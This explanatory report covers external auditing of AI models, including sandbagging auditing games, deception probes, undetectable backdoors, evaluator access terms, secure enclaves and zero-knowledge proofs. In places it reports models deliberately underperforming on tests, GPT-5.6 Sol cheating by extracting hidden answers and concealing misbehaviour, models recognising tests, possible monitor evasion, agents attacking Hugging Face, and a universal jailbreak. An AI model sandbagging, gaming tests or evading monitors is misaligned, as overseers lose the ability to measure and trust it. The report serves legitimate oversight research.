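The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested the value of retraining in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model is sandbagging if it performs worse on a test than it can, which might make a dangerous model look harmless. A red team prepared five models. Cedar sandbagged on many tests, Oak sandbagged on a single hacking test, and the other three were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

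In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but it couldn't retrain the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and it reported that only Cedar should be deployed. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could retrain them, and it classified two correctly.

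Tossing a coin for each model would give two or three right answers on average. The blue team had the weights in both phases, so the comparison measures the effect of retraining, not of having the weights. With only one team and five models, it can't measure that effect precisely. The team did make some progress that the scores don't show. After retraining, its confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, and it cleared one of the benign models. But it also reversed its classification of Oak, the only model it had classified correctly in the first phase.

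The most successful method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct answer from a test and see how much its score rose. This fully restored Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time during the game to try the method on Oak's hacking test, but the researchers later found that it restored Oak's hidden performance too, raising its score on that test by about 35 percentage points.

Some benign models improved too. One gained ten points on a difficult science test, and the blue team continued to suspect it. This is a problem mainly for an auditor who wants to accuse someone of hiding an ability. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score, which is the better estimate whatever the reason for the lower one.

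The method also needs a correct answer to the kind of task on which the model is underperforming. Fine-tuning on other tasks raised Cedar's scores but not Oak's, and training the models to stop refusing requests restored neither model's performance. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct answer to train on. The researchers also warn that models with planted sandbagging may be easier to restore than models that came to underperform in some other way.

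The best method in the first phase was the use of probes, classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. Cedar scored high on many tests, more consistently than any other model. But the probes also reacted to harmless verbal habits, and they gave one benign model a high score because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. The team couldn't separate the real signal from the false alarms, so it largely ignored the probes, even though they seem to have been right about Cedar.

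Black-box methods had worked better in a trial game, where the red team made little effort to hide anything. The blue team spent 40 person-hours reading transcripts and trying prompts. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and did not accuse any benign models. How well these methods work therefore depends largely on whether anyone has tried to defeat the audit.

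### Other tests that alter the model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied such tests more generally in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tried to restore harmful knowledge that training had removed from language models. Five of their attacks worked through the input, and six changed the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning could undo even the best removal methods within 16 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights).

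They also found that the success of attacks that altered a model predicted how well new attacks through the input would work, and tended to overestimate it. This gives auditors a reason to alter even a closed model, though its users can't.

Altering the model may also help auditors find faults that appear only under a particular condition. Lamerton and Roger, whose models were secretly loyal to one politician, note that an auditor could in principle test every combination of politician and triggering condition. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 100,000 conversations, and the list might not include the right condition. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that avoids this search. Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers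 exposed hidden behaviours, even though the researchers did not use the trigger and the examples did not closely match the behaviour. They have so far shown this only in controlled settings and have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

Auditors don't necessarily need a copy of the weights to fine-tune a model on their own data, and Charnock and colleagues count such fine-tuning as grey-box access.

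### When internal access matters

Goyal and colleagues separately varied how much of the model the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. Their auditor is a small neural network that learns to do one particular audit. The results differed greatly between the three audits they tried.

The first task, tested on 1,650 small classifiers, was to estimate the gap between how a model treats two groups of people. Seeing the internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Making more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use them. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

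In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the final decisions stayed at 0.5 however many queries it made. An auditor that saw the model's raw score and all its internal layers reached about 0.69 on average.

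The third audit tested how well an auditor could detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same measure, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no activations scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing, so limited grey-box access gave most of the benefit. But these scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others, and more access sometimes lowered the score. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect should therefore place little trust in the higher scores.

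Access to a model's internals also helps auditors less if the model readily explains itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models learned to give a true explanation of their rule, some a false one and some none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

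When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several other white-box tools, including two from AuditBench, did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that any such tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). Here I is the information, in nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor knows from the queries and explanations. A gain of five percentage points requires an I of at least 0.005. If the output only repeats what the auditor could have learned by asking, I is zero and the tool adds nothing.

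Auditors may not need internal access to small models with few inputs, because they can query them thoroughly. Liu and Yang, whose AI auditor found nearly all the flaws planted in stroke models, had previously tested an AI auditor on simulated networks. It described and audited the networks equally well whether it saw the weights or could only send queries, as long as it had a calculation tool.

### Planted faults and real ones

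Almost all of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted in open-weight models much smaller than the frontier systems that worry regulators most. Planting a fault can also change the model in other ways. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had taught some of their models to invent replies from the user. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

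Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, systematically examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training had damaged their general ability to hold a conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. They then planted the same rules by a gentler method. One white-box tool, which reads likely output words from a model's intermediate calculations, tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. *Pando* may therefore understate how well that tool works.

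Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed gradually during training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

The experiments support giving auditors more access, but how strongly depends on the method and the question. The case is strongest for retraining the model and for audits where the outputs alone can't settle the question, such as whether a developer has substituted one answer for another. It is weaker for current interpretability tools, which often added nothing and sometimes misled the auditor. For measuring unequal treatment, more queries are probably more useful than access to the model's internals.

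Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted flaws can't be found in any feasible amount of computing time, even with the weights. An auditor therefore can't certify a model from a dishonest developer as free of hidden flaws just by inspecting its weights. The proof covers particular kinds of model and doesn't imply that ordinary faults are undetectable.

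## What access do outside auditors of closed models get?

Outsiders can examine a closed model before release, or see anything behind its public interface, only on terms the developer accepts. A few organisations do this regularly. METR, a non-profit, studies what AI systems can do without human help and how far they speed up AI research. Apollo Research has tested several models for deception. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish.

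Some of the terms of outside auditors' access are public. METR described its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026) and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) resulted from a much longer stay inside the company. Reuters reported on other arrangements in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

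| Subject | Examiner | Time | Access | Developer's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Final model and a "railfree" version, raw reasoning text, answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | Programming interface, for capability tests | Review and editing, with METR signing off the final text |
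| Pace of AI research at Anthropic | METR | 11 weeks | Internal data, results of unreleased models, staff interviews | Redaction of anything not public |
| An attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research | 6 days over three visits | Transcripts, with a fuller set only on the last visit | Redaction, and comments on the draft |
| Chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | SecureBio | Under way in October | Narrow investigation | Approval |
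| Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | METR | Continuing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Narrow redactions, but no veto |

### Tests before a release

Auditors often get little time. In 2025, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half of the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

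METR ran five tasks on Opus 5.5, called its evaluation preliminary, and said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its safety policy. In the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research in a sustained way, and added that external testing had produced findings "consistent with this determination". The remark about external testing is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that outsiders had checked the conclusion.

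METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the result of a short test can depend on the evaluator's judgement. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

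Evaluators may also get a different version of the model than the public does. The outside testers AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But METR had an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In this case the difference probably made METR's estimate too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low. Giving evaluators more time before a release can make the problem worse, because the developer may keep changing the model while they work.

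The same thing can happen with the filters around a model. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way past its safeguards on any kind of dangerous cybersecurity request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

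Government institutes sometimes get more than the programming interface. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design, known weaknesses and the scores they assign to requests. But even government institutes need the developer's consent. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but not its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI resumed testing with Mythos 5.2.

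### Working inside the companies

In 2026, some evaluators began to examine developers as well as their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports on a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Later in the year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities in the companies' defences that nobody could have found by questioning a chatbot.

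METR's longest investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company provided data on training and computing power, the results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. The two estimates are close, given the uncertainty. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models, so no outsider could have made it from public information.

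In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which gives evaluators similar publication rights and employee-like access.

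### Levels of access and levels of assurance

With terms this varied, "external testing" covers very different amounts of scrutiny. Two proposals from January 2026 try to make the differences clear. Charnock and colleagues grade the model access, information and time a developer gives an evaluator, and combine them into three access levels, each including everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What an evaluator can establish |
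|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access to several versions, including one with no training to refuse; raw reasoning text; filters on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control of the decoding strategy, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings of connected tools; at least 20 business days | What the model can do when someone works hard to bring it out, and how safeguards stand up to targeted attacks |
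| AL3 | Activations, gradients, retraining towards any goal, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and for models that pose little risk, and they think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. They would use AL3 when a model's abilities have increased sharply and the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. Judged by time alone, METR's test of Opus 5.5 did not reach AL1.

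More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for less of another. An evaluator with complete training records but only black-box access may still miss a hidden trigger, and one with three days has no time to read a thousand pages of internal results. Output probabilities are one partial exception, because they reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs and so help when time is short. Charnock and colleagues based their access levels on published information about current practice, so developers may privately give some evaluators more access than the levels suggest.

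Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern one system. For example, they might conclude that a chatbot resisted their attacks, assuming the company gave them the version it claimed to. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. At AAL-3, they take still less on trust. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

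Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the best existing practice in January 2026. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR seems to have gone some way towards AAL-2 during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, because it examined internal data and interviewed staff about research across the whole company. But its work addressed only one question and did not cover the company's security or its safeguards against misuse.

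### Has anyone outside had white-box access?

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. The experiments that show its benefits all used models whose weights the researchers already had. Developers had at various times offered fine-tuning on custom data, output probabilities and some control over decoding, which are all forms of grey-box access.

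METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest to a counterexample since then. CNA's account of it does not mention weights, activations or gradients, so it is unclear whether METR can inspect them through the internal systems it can use. But METR is not allowed access to the architecture, so it doesn't have full white-box access, and the finding from January probably still holds. Anthropic's staff used interpretability research to assess Mythos 5.2, so the tools exist inside the company. Outsiders can read the results but so far have no known way to repeat the work.

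### Models that stay inside the company

The public can't test a model that its developer keeps for internal use. METR's work at Anthropic revealed several such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, according to Mowshowitz. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence of how much the model helped, but they show that staff were already using a model the public couldn't test.

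Withholding a dangerous model from the public keeps strangers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm if it escapes its test environment, if someone steals it, or if employees come to rely on its faulty work. Withholding it also means that it doesn't go through a pre-release test. This is a large part of why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies.

They warn against examining one part and drawing conclusions about the whole, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks and report that the company has that risk under control. But the risk also depends on the software around the model, on who can reach the computers that run it, and on whether managers act on warnings. To judge those, an auditor needs governance records, information about how the company uses its computing power, and interviews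 with staff.

Models' ability to recognise tests strengthens this argument. In 2025, Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have shown little deception in tests because it recognised them as tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In that case, transcripts of ordinary work inside the company, which only the company has, are better evidence than more test questions.

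METR reached a similar view from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since the same monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour. If later models appear to behave better, they may have improved or they may have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot show which, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

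### Who controls what evaluators publish

An evaluator's access is of limited use to anyone else if the developer can suppress the findings. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it thought it reasonable for developers to check such reports for trade secrets.

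In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted only confidential information redacted, not approval over full reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

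Redaction alone can still remove a lot of evidence. In METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, the company cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the missing evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers know what METR concluded and that evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusion, so they get much less assurance than METR did.

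Publishing the conclusion was still useful. Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to argue that Anthropic should already treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached the threshold in its safety policy for doubling the pace of AI research. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met that threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about trade secrets. According to Reuters, they fear that evaluators who work inside one company could carry what they learn to a rival. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could pass on trade secrets unintentionally. They propose borrowing controls from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts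 that expire, logs of every file opened, and dividing sensitive material among several people. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

These precedents work best for information that an auditor needs to see but the public doesn't. Sometimes, though, the sensitive information is the audit's finding itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster and so increase the risk that METR was worried about. This is a serious reason, but it is also very convenient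 for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider who can't see the redacted passages can't tell which motive mattered more. One possible remedy is to give regulators the full text in some cases and the public a shorter one, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits generally.

Outside access also creates security risks. An evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and thieves could steal an evaluator's notes or passwords. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case, but the incidents show that evaluators can be targets. Testing can also go wrong without an attacker. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after an incident caused partly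 by failures in security controls and partly by the model's behaviour, although investigators found no real-world harm. Evaluators can avoid holding the weights by working through a programming interface or on the developer's premises. This prevents the worst kind of theft, that of the weights from the evaluator, but thieves could still steal notes or passwords.

The last reason is cost. Someone at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and supervise, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms instead of negotiating each contract. That would save some staff time but wouldn't remove the commercial cost of waiting four weeks to release a finished model, which is probably the harder problem when competitors release new models every few weeks.

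### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most of these arrangements the developer chooses the evaluator, so it can pick one that is likely to be lenient or decline to invite back one that was strict. METR has reduced its financial dependence on developers. It evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to grant it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

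METR and Redwood Research have described this pressure in their own work. They investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had planned for two days of investigation and agreed to more after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that these edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that, when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

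There is also evidence to the contrary. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access. But a well-known evaluator may be able to criticize Anthropic more bluntly than a new one that needs the company's approval to publish.

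More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues propose rules closer to those for financial auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate non-profit body would accredit auditors, using standards that the government approves, and could revoke their accreditation.

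Several of the people who made these proposals work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and so would gain from a larger market for audits. The proposals would also make it harder for those organisations to please their clients. None of the rules stops a developer from refusing an audit altogether, but Brundage and colleagues hope insurers and government buyers will make refusal expensive.

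## Can a closed model be examined without handing it over?

An auditor with full access to a closed model could copy its weights, which developers guard closely. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test is much less useful once the developer has seen the questions, which may end up in the next model's training data even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of 31 models.

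Four main methods let an auditor work on a model without being able to copy it: remote tools, supervised work on the developer's premises, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. Some also hide the test from the developer, and some produce evidence that a third party can check.

### Remote tools and supervised rooms

With remote tools, the weights stay on the developer's computers and the auditor sends instructions. For example, an auditor could submit a program that runs a thousand prompts, trains a classifier on the activations and returns only the classifier's accuracy. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and it permits every white-box technique except copying the weights.

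The interface also has to limit what it returns, because enough activations and gradients would let an auditor reconstruct some of the weights. Returning only summaries is safer but makes the auditor less likely to notice unexpected problems. The developer can also see every prompt. The auditor has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards for on-site work that are routine in other industries: document review rooms, escorts, visitor screening and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then need some assurance that the summary was complete.

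Neither method needs much new technology, but developers have been slow to agree to them. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for tests such as probing activations, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. They name no outside evaluator, so their remark doesn't contradict what Charnock and colleagues found.

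### The hash-and-sign protocol

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a program on secret data and can sign a statement of what it ran. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

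The signed statement identifies files by their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single number in the weights gives a different string. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that combines these tools. In the simplified version below, an auditor has 1,000 secret requests for dangerous help and wants to show how many a closed model refuses.

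1. The developer publishes H(W), the hash of the weights. The auditor publishes H(T), the hash of the test, which consists of the requests and the program that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it with software that both have inspected. The enclave creates a public key for encrypting files and a private key for decrypting them. The chip signs a report containing the public key and M, the hash of the software.
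3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare M with the value they expect. If it matches, they encrypt their files so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and upload them.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test. The model refuses 962 of the 1,000 requests.
5. The chip signs a statement containing M, H(W), H(T) and the score of 962. The enclave posts the statement to a public log and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.
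6. A reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the three hashes with the published ones.

If the developer changed 962 to 992, the signature would no longer match the statement. If it uploaded a more cautious model, the hash in the statement would differ from the one the developer had published. The reader can detect both tricks without seeing the weights or the requests.

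### What the signature leaves open

If the hardware and software are sound, a valid signature shows that these weights got this score on this test, but not that the test was any good. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) write in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that such a statement is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If all 1,000 requests were so crude that any model would refuse them, the score of 962 would be genuine but nearly meaningless.

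A developer could also have many models tested and publicise only the best result. Trask and colleagues write that one leading company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer. A public log would reveal this only if it recorded every run.

The hardware may also be flawed. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about the layout of its memory. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, an attacker could forge its signatures. The parties could repeat the audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers could rely on whichever manufacturer they trusted. But this puts the weights and the test at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak them.

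The signature also doesn't show that the public is using the audited model, since a developer could have one model audited and serve another. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues propose serving users from enclaves too, with a signed statement for each reply.

A single score can hide a problem that the individual answers would reveal. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy looks good although it works much better on white and male faces. Publishing every answer would let others discover the disparity, but it would also give competitors material for training a copycat model.

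### Enclave pilots

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried out an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on what to run took most of the rest.

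Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models, so it produced fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for the rest.

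To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they also had to compress it by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original on the GPU. Their protocol can prove that one model is a compressed version of the other, but a safety score for the compressed version may not hold for the original.

Google DeepMind ran the first such pilot with a closed model in 2026. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a small one from 2025 and ran in an enclave that included one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested it with prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a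 proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

Trask and colleagues report no scores from these tests. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from Nvidia's earlier measurements, not from the pilot. In the protocol above, the enclave computes the score, but here AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so an outsider would have to trust their scoring.

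The pilot also did not fully implement its design. Both parties need to know that the software in the enclave won't send their secrets out, but a developer's code for running its model is often also secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, while a separate program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. Gemini's software relies on Google's own operations, and replacing them all would have been too much work, so AVERI agreed to proceed with some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

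Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get the same hash. Without that check, M shows that the enclave ran some fixed program, but not which one. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report, so AVERI had to trust the company it was hiding its questions from. Even so, the questions were better protected than in an ordinary test through Google's API, where Google would have received them unencrypted.

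NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that could inform voluntary standards. Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review are currently a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a published fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question. People checking the proof would not have to trust a chip manufacturer, because the proof relies on mathematics.

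The developer writes the model's calculation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers and encodes the numbers as polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. A false step produces a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) agree at no more than d points, so if the checker compares them at a point chosen at random from q possibilities, the chance of missing the difference is at most d/q. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws such points from a set of about 2^124. If d were one million, the chance of missing a false step would be less than 2^−104. The checker can therefore verify the whole calculation at a few random points, and additional random numbers keep the values at those points from revealing anything about the weights.

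These proofs used to be too slow to be practical for large models. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, and the file they used to make the proof was 219 GB. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, another 2024 system, on a much larger model.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). The company tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its top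 speed of about 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number.

| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
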